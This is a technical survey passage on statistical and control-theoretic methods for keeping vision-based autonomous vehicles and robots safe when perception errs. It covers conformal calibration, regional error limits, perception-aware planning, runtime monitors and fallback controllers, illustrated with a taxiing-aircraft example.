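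As with the taxiing model, these proofs apply to the generator, not the camera. For each state, the generator and the perception network define a contract, the set of all readings the network gives for images the generator can produce there. Extending the proofs to the real camera requires showing that the network's reading of the camera image is always in this set. This conformance condition can hold even if the camera image differs from every generated image.

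Akinwande and colleagues compare the median and interquartile range of the readings for camera images and generated images, but a safety proof depends on the extremes. The training images also come from runs where the controller received the true state, so they show the path of a car with perfect perception. The generator may be least reliable in the states that a car reaches only because of its own perception errors.

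## Statistical guarantees when the controller changes what is seen

A safety proof needs a limit on the perception error, and for a trained network that limit has to come from a finite number of measurements. Conformal prediction uses measured errors to compute a limit that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. It needs no model of the network and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the next error must come from the same distribution as the measured ones. A controller can break this condition by moving the machine into states unlike those where the errors were measured.

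### Nine errors and a tenth

Suppose an engineer measures a network's error on nine images and sorts the results: 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 31 cm. She wants an upper limit that has at least an 80% chance of holding for a tenth image. If all ten images come from the same source, the tenth error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. She can set the limit at the eighth-smallest measured error, 20 cm, because the tenth error exceeds it only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten.

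In general, with $N$ measured scores and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the limit is the score at rank

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest. For 95%, nine measurements aren't enough, because the formula asks for the tenth of nine scores and the limit is then infinite. The smallest number that works is 19.

The argument uses only one property of the data, which statisticians call exchangeability: every order of the $N+1$ scores is equally likely.

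The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a limit that is too low, and that limit is used for every later image. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *Perceive With Confidence*, guard against this by setting the limit at a higher-ranked score. With 400 scores and a target of 85%, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest score. Their rule takes the 357th, so at least 85% of later scores fall within the limit unless the calibration set was one of the unluckiest 1%.

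### The same network on a different path

Consecutive images from one run look almost alike, so they aren't exchangeable with images from other runs. A common solution treats the whole run as one measurement and scores it by its largest error. In the side-marking example, the network reports $x-2$ instead of $x$ between 1 and 3 m to the right of the centreline. If runs start where good tracking would leave the aircraft, 97.7% of them never enter this band, so their largest error is zero. The 95% limit on a run's largest error is therefore 0 m, and it holds for new runs of the same kind.

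The engineer now moves the controller's target 1.2 m to the right to keep clear of a vehicle parked to the left of the runway. An aircraft that starts on the centreline enters the band after 18 steps. Its reading jumps from 1 m right of the centreline to 1 m left, so the controller steers further right, by about 22 cm in the first step. About 23 steps later the aircraft reaches the outer edge of the band, at 3 m, and then keeps crossing it. Every run now contains errors of 2 m, although the calibrated limit was 0 m with 95% probability and the network, the light and the paint have not changed.

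Dixit and colleagues warned that a robot acting on its calibrated output can reach states outside the calibration data, even if the engineer doesn't move the target.

### Scoring a room by its worst view

Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem with a score that doesn't depend on the robot's route. Their robot walks on four legs through rooms it has never seen, and a detector draws a box around each obstacle. To score a room, software runs the detector from each position in a fixed set $S$ and finds how far the boxes must grow before they cover every visible obstacle. If $q_i(s)$ is the growth needed at position $s$ in room $i$, the room's score is the largest of these:

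$$U_i = \max_{s \in S}\; q_i(s)$$

The unit of sampling is now the room, and rooms are exchangeable if the calibration rooms and the new one come from the same population. Conformal prediction over the room scores gives a single margin, and the robot expands every box by that margin before planning. With a target of 85%, the expanded boxes cover all visible obstacles from every position in the set in at least 85% of new rooms. Changing the planner only changes which of these positions the robot visits, so the guarantee still holds.

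Limiting the average share of misses over positions, instead of scoring the worst view, can leave a robot missing the same obstacle every time it passes. Suppose that in every room nine positions out of ten need no growth in the boxes and the tenth, right beside a chair, needs 0.6 m. Without growth, 10% of the views miss something, so a calibration that allows 15% leaves the boxes as they are, and a robot whose route passes that chair misses it every time. The worst-view score is 0.6 m, the growth needed at that position.

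In the hardware trials, worst-view calibration enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m and averaged calibration by 0.02 m. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with worst-view calibration, but collided in half of them with averaged calibration. In simulation, the boxes grew by 0.75 m and 0.05 m, respectively.

Moving every side of a box out by 0.73 m turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle nearly two metres wide, and closes a 1.4 m gap between two chairs. The robot recovers part of this space by filtering its map, which divides the floor into occupied, free and unknown parts. A place stays occupied only while every new view puts it inside a grown box, and a single view that shows it free clears it. In a room where the guarantee holds, the grown boxes contain the obstacle from every position, so their overlap contains it too. The overlap shrinks as the robot moves around, which reopens gaps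 for the planner.

The filter is safe only with a limit that holds for all positions at once. With the averaged calibration, a single miss would remove a real chair from the map, and later correct views couldn't put it back.

Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with a network that predicts the occupied space in finer detail. In simulated rooms with intricate geometry, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal by 46%, and no run had a collision. They ran the real robot more than three times as fast, and its safety lead over the baselines grew from 40 to 46.7 points.

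### What the guarantee over rooms covers

Dixit and colleagues say that a larger shift in the visited states leads to more collisions. Their own test with the more goal-directed planner, described earlier, doesn't fit this. With that planner, the robot with averaged calibration missed obstacles in more trials but collided in 2% instead of 14%. A missed chair leads to a collision only if the path goes through it, and perhaps the new planner cut fewer corners around furniture. The evidence for worst-view calibration therefore comes mainly from the hardware trials, where the two calibrations gave very different results.

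The worst case also covers only a finite sample of states. Dixit and colleagues fixed 2,000 states and had the planner build its paths from the same set, so "any planner" means any planner that looks only from those states. If they were positions spread evenly over an 8 by 8 m room, neighbours would be about 18 cm apart. A legged robot never stands exactly on one of them, and between two of them one chair leg might hide another.

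The probability is over rooms, so a robot that works in one place could fail there repeatedly. If 10% of runways had a misleading side marking, the 85% limit on the error would be 0 m, yet aircraft could be captured every day on those runways. If 20% had one, the limit would be 2 m on every runway, including those without the marking. The guarantee also requires that the obstacles stay where they are and that the calibration rooms resemble the new ones in lighting and furniture.

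### Regional limits for one controller

Once the controller is final, an engineer can calibrate on the runs it produces, but the resulting limit on perception error may be too loose to prove anything. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tighten it by computing a separate limit for each region of the state space.

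The method uses many closed-loop runs, recorded with the true state at every step. For region $i$, a run's score is its largest error during the steps it spent there. Conformal prediction on these scores gives a limit $\eta_i$ that a new run's score exceeds with probability at most $\alpha_i$. The probability that a new run exceeds the limit in any region is therefore at most $\sum_i \alpha_i$, which is set to 5%. So with probability at least 95%, every error in a new run stays within the limit of the region where it happens. This holds even if errors are correlated in time or depend on the run's history, because the scores cover the whole run.

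In the side-marking example, suppose the runs' starting positions are spread evenly over 8 m and there is one cut at 1 m to the right. The limit is then 0 m to the left of the cut and 2 m to the right. A single limit for the whole run would be 2 m everywhere, since 37.5% of runs end at the marking. Separate limits for each time step would also be 2 m everywhere, because at least a quarter of the runs are in the band at every step.

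Setting limits by region also takes fewer runs than setting them by time step. Splitting 5% equally over 90 time steps requires 1,799 runs before any limit is finite, while splitting it over seven regions requires 139 runs that visit each region.

A reachability analysis then uses these limits as the range of possible errors in each region. In the example, the result is that an aircraft that starts within 1 m stays there, as with the perception contract that allowed errors only beyond 1 m.

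### Where to put the cuts

Geng and colleagues let software choose the regions, which are boxes formed by straight cuts along the state variables. It looks for cuts that make the following sum small:

$$\sum_i n_i\,\eta_i \sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of recorded states in region $i$, and the inner sum runs over those states, each with the time step $t$ at which it was recorded. A tight limit therefore matters most in regions where the machine spends much of its time and in the early steps, because uncertainty from those steps grows through the rest of the analysis.

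The sum changes abruptly as the cuts move, so a genetic algorithm is used to choose them. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by mixing the cuts of two survivors and moving some at random. It then returns the best set. One version also chooses how to divide the 5% among the regions, which usually helped a little.

The runs used to choose the cuts can't also be used to set the limits, because the algorithm would find cuts that happen to suit those runs. For the first test system, 500 runs were used to choose the cuts, 1,500 others to set the limits and 2,000 more as a check.

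That system was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The other system was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser range readings, and its errors concentrate near the corner. The table compares the regional limits with those from the best earlier method, which sets a limit for each time step. For each method, it shows the variant with the smallest reachable sets.

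| | Regional limits | Limits per time step |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: width of the reachable sets, summed over 90 steps | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: analysis time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: proved distance to the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car: test runs within the limits | 97.5% | 94.6% |
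| Racing car: analysis time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

On Mountain Car, using seven regions shrank the sets by a fifth. Using only two regions did much worse than the time-based limits, so the method helps only with enough regions, and the analysis generally takes longer as regions are added. On the racing car, the gain is about a centimetre of clearance, perhaps because every run takes the same corner at the same throttle, so the time step already indicates roughly where the car is.

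For a single yes-or-no question, such runs can give a stronger result without conformal prediction. If none of 2,000 test runs hits the wall, the crash rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, whereas the reachability result guarantees safety in only 95% of runs. The reachability analysis adds a proved clearance and a map of where the car can be.

### Why a new controller needs new runs

The regional limits appear only in the proof, and the car never acts on them, so calibration doesn't affect the data. If the engineer uses the limits to make the steering more cautious, the car has a new controller. Its runs aren't exchangeable with the old ones, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

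The limits set for each region may not hold under a different controller, because a region records only some of the state. The racing car's regions depend only on its position, so a different controller may cross the same region at another heading and get worse readings there. It may also stay in a region longer and take more readings, and the largest of 40 errors tends to exceed the largest of five.

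Some regions have no data. The racing car's best division had 20 boxes, and only nine contained a recorded state. The analysis needs a limit everywhere, so Geng and colleagues merge each empty box into the neighbour with the lowest limit. This does little harm with the old controller, whose runs almost never enter the empty boxes. But the limit could be badly wrong for the taxiing aircraft with its new target 1.2 m to the right. If all the old runs stayed within 1 m of the centreline, the band containing the new target would get a limit of zero from its neighbour, and the target would pass the analysis.

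### Testing an old guarantee at a new site

The environment can change as well as the controller. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a guarantee from one environment still applies in another.

One method is to divide the state space into tiles, place the machine in each tile, and count how often the network gives each possible estimate. These counts give a range for the probability of each estimate in each tile. A model checker, which is software that searches all the ways a model can behave, then finds the lowest probability of success for any values within those ranges. That lowest probability is the guarantee for the original environment.

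The test uses runs recorded at the new site, with both true states and estimates. For each tile, a Bayesian calculation gives the plausible probabilities at the new site, and the tile's score is the share of these inside the range from the first environment. Suppose the network misread 20 of 100 images in a tile in the first environment, which gives a 95% range of 12.7% to 29.2% for the true rate. If it also misreads 20 of 100 at the new site, the tile scores about 96%. If it misreads only 8, the tile scores about 9% even though the network has improved, because the test measures agreement with the model, not safety.

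Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that walks to a waypoint whose position it estimates with noise. Four data sets from the unchanged environment got overall scores between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten from environments with a constant bias in the estimates scored 0.00, and in those the agent reached its goal in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. These were easy cases, since the smallest bias was 2.45 units and the agent had to get within 2 units of the waypoint. The researchers left out smaller biases because they couldn't clearly label them as inside or outside the model.

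The overall score is the median over all tiles, so it can change little when fewer than half the tiles change. The side marking affects only 2 m of an 8 m strip. If workers painted it after the first calibration, about a quarter of the tiles would score near zero, the median would barely move, and aircraft would start to settle 2 m from the centreline. The theorem covers the strictest version, which takes the lowest tile score. Peper and colleagues don't use that version in practice, because tiles with few recorded states score low even when nothing has changed.

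Their guarantee is also loose. In the unchanged environment, the proved lower bound on the success rate was 58%, but all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded. The bound depends heavily on tile size. In one comparison, it was 3.6% with tiles one unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide.

The model draws new surroundings at every step, so, like Watson and colleagues' model of TaxiNet, it can't represent a faded stretch of paint that misleads the network ten times in a row. But the data come from every tile rather than from the controller's own runs, so if the estimates depend only on the tile, a new controller requires a new model-checking run but no new images. The experiments don't test this, because they changed only the estimates and kept the controller fixed.

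### Recalibrating in rounds

An engineer who keeps improving a controller could recalibrate the limit on fresh runs after each change. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of runs is $d$, a limit that held with probability $1-\alpha$ still holds with probability at least $1-\alpha-d$ until the next recalibration.

Suppose the engineer moves the aircraft's target to the right by 10 cm per round, and runs start around the target with a spread of 0.5 m. The starting distributions before and after one move differ by a total variation distance of 8%, so the old 95% limit still holds for at least 87% of runs. It actually holds for 96.4%, because few of the runs that changed entered the band. After the second move it holds for 94.5%. Given enough runs, the recalibrated limit then jumps from 0 to 2 m, and the engineer learns about the marking while only one aircraft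 in 18 is captured. With the single 1.2 m move described earlier, the engineer got no such warning.

When the controller uses the error limit to choose its path, repeated calibration may never settle on one limit. Suppose the planner passes the parked vehicle on the right if the limit is below 0.5 m, and otherwise waits on the centreline. Calibration on the centreline gives a limit of zero, so the planner passes on the right and meets errors of 2 m. The next calibration gives a limit of 2 m, so the planner waits on the centreline, and calibration there gives zero again. Each limit is correct for the runs that produced it, but using it changes the planner's path, so it is wrong for the runs that follow.

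What the engineer needs is a limit $q$ that holds for the controller acting on $q$. If $\pi_q$ is that controller and $Q_{95}(\pi_q)$ the 95% limit calculated from its runs, the condition is

$$Q_{95}(\pi_q) \le q$$

In this example, never lowering the limit leads to one that holds. Once calibration has returned 2 m, the planner keeps that value and waits, and fresh runs on the centreline stay well within it. The drawback is that the aircraft will wait for every parked vehicle, even where the runway has no marking.

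The final check needs runs that were not used to choose $q$. Geng and colleagues' Mountain Car test used 1,500 runs for each set of limits, and at that scale five rounds take 7,500 runs. In some of these runs the controller acts on wrong readings, so they belong in a simulator. Each round also adds to the chance that a bad limit passes by luck, so the engineer has to divide the allowed failure probability among the rounds.

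### Cost, caution and what voids the result

| Method | Data it needs | How cautious it is | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst view per room (Dixit and colleagues) | hundreds of rooms with known obstacles, 2,000 states in each | 0.73 m added to boxes in the hardware trials | rooms unlike the calibration rooms, moving obstacles, views outside the fixed sample |
| Regional limits (Geng and colleagues) | 2,000 closed-loop runs with true states, then days of computing | close to the 95% target | a new controller, new starting states or new surroundings |
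| Interval model with a site test (Peper and colleagues) | 100 or 200 estimates in each tile, then runs at every new site | proved 58% where all runs succeeded | errors that persist from step to step; with the median score, changes in fewer than half the tiles |
| Recalibration in rounds | a fresh set of runs per round | grows if the limit never goes down | any later change to the controller or the surroundings |

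Worst-view scoring suits a robot whose planner is updated often, because engineers can change the planner without collecting new data. With 400 rooms and 2,000 views of each, it requires comparing 800,000 detector outputs with the truth, which is practical mainly in simulation. Regional limits suit a product whose controller won't change, such as a vehicle that drives one route.

The two could be combined. An engineer could sample many runways, survey each one over the whole strip, and score it by its worst error in each region. With enough runways, the limits would vary with the aircraft's position and still hold for any controller. For the taxiing aircraft, if a fifth of runways had the marking, the limits would be zero within 1 m of the centreline and 2 m in the band to the right. An engineer who wanted to move the target to 1.2 m would know about the 2 m limit before the first run.

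## Designing controllers that avoid or leave poorly perceived states

An engineer who knows in which states a perception module goes wrong can change the controller so that the machine avoids those states, passes through them quickly or detects that it is in one. Control theorists have worked on a version of this problem since about 1960.

### Actions that also change what the machine knows

A controller's action moves the machine and can also change how accurately the machine estimates its position at the next step. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this double role in 1960, and it became known as the dual effect. For example, an aircraft that turns away from a low sun changes both its path and the quality of its next image.

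In the standard textbook problem, actions have only the first role. Let $\Sigma$ be the variance of the aircraft's uncertainty about its offset, and let every reading contain random noise of variance $W$. Combining the old estimate with one new reading gives

$$\frac{1}{\Sigma_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{\Sigma} + \frac{1}{W}$$

The action doesn't appear here, so the uncertainty shrinks at the same rate whatever the controller does. An engineer can therefore design the best estimator, design the controller as if the estimate were exact, and combine the two without losing performance. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed in 1974 that this works for linear systems with quadratic costs (costs that grow with the square of the offset and of the steering), as long as actions have no dual effect, meaning they don't also change the uncertainty.

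If the noise depends on the state, $W$ becomes $W(x)$, and the controller affects the noise by changing $x$. The best steering then depends on the uncertainty in the aircraft's state estimate, which the separate design does not account for.

The side marking causes a harder problem because its error is systematic rather than random. A reading of 0.5 m fits a position 0.5 m from the centreline and also one 2.5 m from it, which is inside the band of wrong readings. Distinguishing the two requires crossing the edge of the band or using another source of information, because more readings from the same place would still fit both.

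### Routes chosen for good perception

Before satellite navigation, ships often stayed close to the coast because sailors could work out their position from it. *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, by Roy and Thrun, applies the same idea to a wheeled robot. Their planner represents the robot's state by its position, its heading and the entropy of its position estimate, which measures how widely the estimate is spread. Software computes in advance how each move would change the entropy, using a map and a model of the laser scanner. The planner looks for a route that is short and ends with low entropy.

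*Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) compares two planners on a map of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. The shortest-path planner sent the robot straight across an open floor where its laser could detect nothing. The coastal planner sent it first to an obstacle, which it used to correct its position estimate, and then to the goal. The robot's uncertainty about its position at the goal was lower with the coastal planner at every laser range tested, and the difference was largest at short ranges. A version that also avoids crowds, which block the sensor, ran on the robot Minerva during its two weeks as a museum guide.

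The method assumes that the position estimate has a single peak, though Roy and Thrun acknowledge that estimates with several peaks are common for moving robots. At the side marking, the estimate has two peaks 2 m apart. A single peak fitted to both with equal weight would be centred halfway between them, where the aircraft isn't.

The light-dark problem shows when a detour is worth its cost. In the version that Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations*, use, a robot on a plane has to reach the point (0, 0). The light is best at $x = 5$, and each position reading has noise of variance

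$$W(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - x)^2$$

The typical error of a reading is therefore 3.5 units at the goal, 2.1 at $x = 2$ and 0.07 at $x = 4.9$. The robot estimates its position as (2, 2), with a variance of 5 in each direction. Its penalty at each step is half the squared distance from the goal plus half the squared length of its move, and the penalty at the end is 200 times the square of the remaining variance.

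Suppose the robot has ten steps. If it goes straight to the goal in two moves and takes its remaining readings there, its variance falls to about 0.96. The movement adds 7 to the cost and the remaining uncertainty adds 183, for a total of 190. If it goes to $x = 4.9$ in two moves, takes a reading in good light and returns in two more, the movement adds about 35 and the uncertainty almost nothing. The detour has a much lower total cost, although it first takes the robot away from its goal.

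With about 31 steps or more, going straight to the goal and waiting there becomes the better plan, because the random noise averages out. The planner would wrongly make the same choice if the error were repeatable, because its model treats all error as random.

To keep the planning manageable, Platt and colleagues assume that every future reading will take its most likely value. The robot replans when a real reading moves its estimate too far from the plan. In their simulation, the robot was actually at (2.5, 0), so it planned its first moves from a wrong position estimate. Readings near $x = 5$ quickly corrected the estimate, and the robot then drove almost straight to the goal. They also prove that, for linear machines and sensors, one version of their method gives the ordinary controller with no detours, which fits the condition for separate design.

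Drones can lose sight of landmarks because they have to tilt to accelerate. Accelerating sideways or forwards at 5 m/s² takes a tilt of about 27°. If a fixed camera sees 30° to each side of its centre, that tilt moves a landmark from the middle of the image almost to the edge. Perception-aware predictive control repeatedly plans the next second or so of flight, and penalizes plans in which landmarks approach the edge of the image or move across it fast enough to blur. The drone then accelerates more gently, or turns to keep the landmark in view. These adjustments conflict with the task when the drone has to swerve hard to miss an obstacle, and the designer has to weight the objectives so that avoiding the collision comes first.

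### Staying where the training data are dense

These planners need a model of where perception is good. An easier alternative is to keep the machine where the training data are dense, on the assumption that a learned component is more accurate there. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) explains why forbidding any action that leads to a rarely recorded state fails to do this.

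Suppose the training data for the taxiing aircraft cover offsets up to 2 m with headings up to 10°, and the aircraft can turn by at most 2° a second. It is half a metre from the centreline and points 10° outwards, which is within the data. Even if it turns back as fast as it can, it is 1.4 m out a second later. That is still within the data, so the rule permits the move. After another second it is 2.1 m out, which is outside the data, and it drifts to 3.1 m before it is parallel to the centreline.

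Kang and colleagues replace the density of the next state with the lowest density the machine would meet on its best possible future path. If $P(x,u)$ is the density of state $x$ and action $u$ in the data, the function they compute satisfies

$$G(x,u) = \max\Big\{-\log P(x,u),\; \min_{u'} G(x_{\text{next}}, u')\Big\}$$

A high $G$ means the machine will have to pass through poorly covered states. The calculation starts from $-\log P$ and applies the formula repeatedly, looking one step further ahead each time. A controller that only takes actions with $G$ below a threshold can always find another such action at the next step. Checking the density over a longer plan doesn't give the same protection, because for every planning length there are data sets in which the machine enters poorly covered states just after the plan ends.

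They tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a model of blood-sugar control, with learned models of the dynamics in place of perception modules. With a loose threshold, the hopper's controller exploited errors in the learned model and the hopper fell over. With a medium threshold it hopped to its target, and with a strict one it stood still. A threshold meant to keep a robot out of unfamiliar states can therefore also leave it stuck. Kang also points out that the function $G$ is learned from the data, so it too becomes less accurate in unfamiliar states.

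A machine that steers by camera can't check the data density at its true position, because it has only an estimate of that position. An aircraft on the side marking estimates its offset from the centreline as zero, where the data are densest, so it passes the check. A density model of the images might do better, but only if images taken on the marking look different from those taken on the centreline.

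Adding operating logs to the data can make this worse. If an engineer adds recordings of captured aircraft without correcting their labels, the area around the marking becomes one of the most densely covered places on the runway, so the constraint allows the aircraft to stay there.

### Weighting errors by what they lead to

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, leave the controller unchanged and train the network to avoid the errors that do most damage. They define a risk $\rho(x, \epsilon)$, the future cost of making error $\epsilon$ in state $x$ if the controller acts on it and later errors follow an assumed error model. To be cautious, they can average only over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The training loss becomes

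$$L_R = L(x, \hat x) + \lambda\,\rho(x,\, \hat x - x)$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the risk.

This risk can differ between the two signs of the error in the side-marking example because it includes the cost of where the aircraft goes next, unlike a weight based on the size of the change in steering.

The estimated risk of a perception error depends strongly on the errors assumed to follow it. Suppose the cost is the aircraft's offset summed over 100 steps. If only the first reading at 2 m is wrong, the aircraft misses one correction of 0.2 m, which adds about 2 to the cost. If every reading in the band is wrong, the aircraft stays at 2 m, which adds about 180. A model that draws errors independently from an average over the runway would give a figure much closer to 2. Corso and colleagues let the error probabilities depend on the state, so their model can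 represent the effect of the marking if the engineer knows about it.

The same risk function guides data collection. The method collects many training images in states where the risk is much higher with the worst perception error than with no error. DAgger instead collects images in whatever states the machine visits. For a system that detects other aircraft with a camera, the method favours situations with just enough time to avoid a collision. If a collision is already unavoidable, better detection makes no difference, so the state gets little weight.

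In 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoidance, risk-driven data alone reduced near collisions by 33% compared with a network trained on evenly sampled images. The risk-sensitive loss alone helped slightly, and the two together reduced them by 37%. In a smaller test, a network learned to balance a pendulum from 50 images. The pendulum stayed up for an average of 152 time steps with evenly sampled images and for the full 500 in every trial with risk-driven images.

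The risk term in the collision study ignores false alarms, which make the system less efficient but don't cause collisions. The ordinary loss still penalises the network for reporting aircraft that aren't there. Corso and colleagues also assume that the network's error depends only on the current state, which excludes systems that combine readings over time, and they offer no safety guarantee.

### Detecting the side marking

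A machine that enters a poorly perceived state needs a way to detect it. The simplest monitor compares each change in the reading with the change that the steering should have produced. In the side-marking example, an aircraft that starts at 5 m moves from 3.28 to 2.95 m on entering the band. Its reading should drop by about 0.3 m but drops by 2.3 m, from 3.28 to 0.95 m. After that, every correction changes the reading by the expected amount, so this monitor can detect the error only on entry.

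The table compares this with other errors the network might make in the same band. The last column gives the change when the aircraft moves 30 cm to the left after entering the band.

| Reading between 1 and 3 m | Change on entry | Change after moving 30 cm left |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ (correct) | −0.33 m | −0.30 m |
| $x - 2$ (the marking) | −2.33 m | −0.30 m |
| $x + 2$ | +1.67 m | −0.30 m |
| $0.2x$ | −2.69 m | −0.06 m |
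| $-x$ | −6.23 m | +0.30 m |
| always 0 (a washed-out image) | −3.28 m | 0 m |

An error in the slope of the reading shows up whenever the aircraft moves, so the monitor can detect it during any correction, but a constant offset shows up only at the edge of the band. If the starting positions are spread evenly from 4 m left to 4 m right, two thirds of the aircraft that the marking captures start inside the band and never cross its edge, so the monitor cannot detect the offset in them.

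The monitor does better if it keeps its earlier estimate. Suppose it rejects the jump and steers by its predicted position, 2.95 m, while still comparing predictions with readings. The 2 m gap between them then remains at every step, and the aircraft crosses the band within 11 steps. Without trusted readings to correct the prediction, random gusts of 0.1 m per step typically add up to an error of 0.33 m over those steps, much less than 2 m.

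The same memory is harmful if the aircraft starts on the marking, because the estimate is then zero from the beginning. When the painted line ends, the reading jumps from 0 to 2 m, and the monitor rejects that jump as well, although the new reading is correct.

An independent sensor gives the monitor a chance to detect a perception error at every step, wherever the aircraft starts. If a satellite receiver has independent errors of typically 1 m, the average of four fixes is typically off by half a metre, so a 2 m disagreement with the camera stands out clearly. In practice the receiver's errors last for some time, so detection may take longer. The sensor must also fail in different places from the camera. A second camera could be misled by the same painted line, and wheel sensors measure only movement, so they can't correct a wrong starting position.

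A deliberate probing manoeuvre can replace the sensor if it is large enough. For an aircraft resting on the marking, a 30 cm move reveals nothing, but a move of 1.05 m to the left takes it out of the band, and it reads 0.95 m instead of the expected −1.05 m. An aircraft on the centreline would read −1.05 m after the same move, but it would then be 1.05 m off its line, only 0.45 m inside Boeing's 1.5 m limit. In a washed-out image, the useful probe is a turn of more than 10° away from the sun, which the aircraft can hold only briefly on a runway.

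### Fallbacks that don't need the camera

Detecting a perception failure helps only if the machine can then do something safe. The fallback controller that Chakraborty and Bansal's group added to TaxiNet prevented some of its failures, but most remained. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) first identify a recovery region, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe using only the information that remains after perception fails. They then let the normal controller take an action only if the machine could still reach that region after a failure.

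For a simulated drone that lands by camera, the recovery region is a safe altitude, where it can fly away without knowing its horizontal position. A drone crossing a road can land on either side but not on the road. Before crossing, it slows and descends until it has established that it can cross safely. In the landing task, the ordinary controller used for comparison assumed that its estimates were always within their limits, and the drone crashed when perception failed.

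The trigger is a detector that flags images unlike the training data, with a threshold set by conformal prediction. In a simulator of the taxiing aircraft, where snow made the network steer into a crash, calibrating the detector took orders of magnitude fewer samples than retraining the network would have. Snow changes the whole image, but the side marking is a harder case because the network confuses the two lines when they look alike, and a detector that uses the same image may confuse them too.

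False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. A ten-minute taxi at one image a second produces 600 images. If false alarms were independent, the detector would need a false alarm rate below about one in 12,000 images to keep the chance of a needless stop under 5%.

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the machine adjusts its error limit while it runs. The limit rises each time the error exceeds it and falls by a smaller amount each time the error doesn't. If the target is for the error to exceed the limit 10% of the time, each rise is nine times as large as each fall. When the limit passes a threshold, the machine switches from a fast policy to a safe one. The rule for adjusting the limit still works when the controller changes what the machine encounters, because it doesn't require new data to resemble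 old data.

The guarantee applies only to the long run. If each adjustment is based on a tenth of the largest possible error, the share of misses over $n$ steps is at most the target plus $11/n$. For a 10% target, that is at most 21% over 100 steps and 11.1% over 1,000. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated highway and on a walking robot that slowed down when its vision became unreliable. They also trained a policy that received the limit as an input and chose its own response, but it did worse than the simple switch in unfamiliar conditions.

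The method needs the true value soon after each prediction. A walking robot gets it when its foot touches the ground. An aircraft taxiing on the marking gets no such correction from its camera, so the method would record zero error and keep lowering the limit. Switching to the safe policy also helps only if that policy makes perception easier. Slowing down reduces blur, but stopping does not take a car out of glare.

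### Acting on the riskiest position that fits the reading

A controller can also respond to uncertainty without a separate fallback. A perception contract, which gives the possible readings in each state, can be inverted to give the set of states that fit each reading. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to produce such sets for a small drone that had to land on a pad. The training penalised both sets that missed the true position and large sets, since a set containing every position would always include the true one but would not help locate the drone.

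The learned sets missed the pad's true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The drone had to switch off its motors within 5 cm of the pad's centre in each horizontal direction and no more than 5 cm above it. It landed safely with the learned sets, but a controller that didn't use them failed the same task. Most of the perception error came from a lack of synchronisation between the camera and the motion-capture system, and this error grows with the drone's speed.

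Miao and colleagues use the sets in a simulated car with lane keeping and cruise control. At each moment, the car picks the state closest to a collision or a lane departure from all those that fit the reading, and acts as if it were in that state. In fog, if the lead vehicle could be anywhere from 10 to 20 m ahead, the car brakes as if it were 10 m ahead.

The experiments covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. Corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, and between 1% and 5.2% longer in individual scenarios. In clear weather, where the networks were already good enough, the correction still made runs about 2.6% longer.

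In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the learned set sometimes didn't contain the true state. The published results show that these failures depended heavily on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Still unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Simple kinematic steering | 15 | 0 |

The networks, roads and weather were the same for all three, so the controller must have affected either which states the car reached or how much harm a wrong set did in those states.

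The safety proof also requires that an action that is safe in one state be safe in every less risky state. This holds for braking, because braking hard enough for a 10 m gap is also hard enough for a 20 m gap. It doesn't hold for steering when the car could be near either edge of the lane, because the two positions need opposite corrections.

With the side marking, the rule frees the aircraft from the band but changes where it settles. A reading of 0.95 m fits positions of both 0.95 and 2.95 m, so the aircraft steers as if it were at 2.95 m and crosses the band at the normal rate. It keeps steering left after leaving the band, because a reading of 0 m also fits 2 m. It settles about 1 m left of the centreline, where the two positions that fit its reading, 1 m to either side of the centreline, are equally risky. This meets Boeing's requirement but leaves the aircraft permanently off the centreline.

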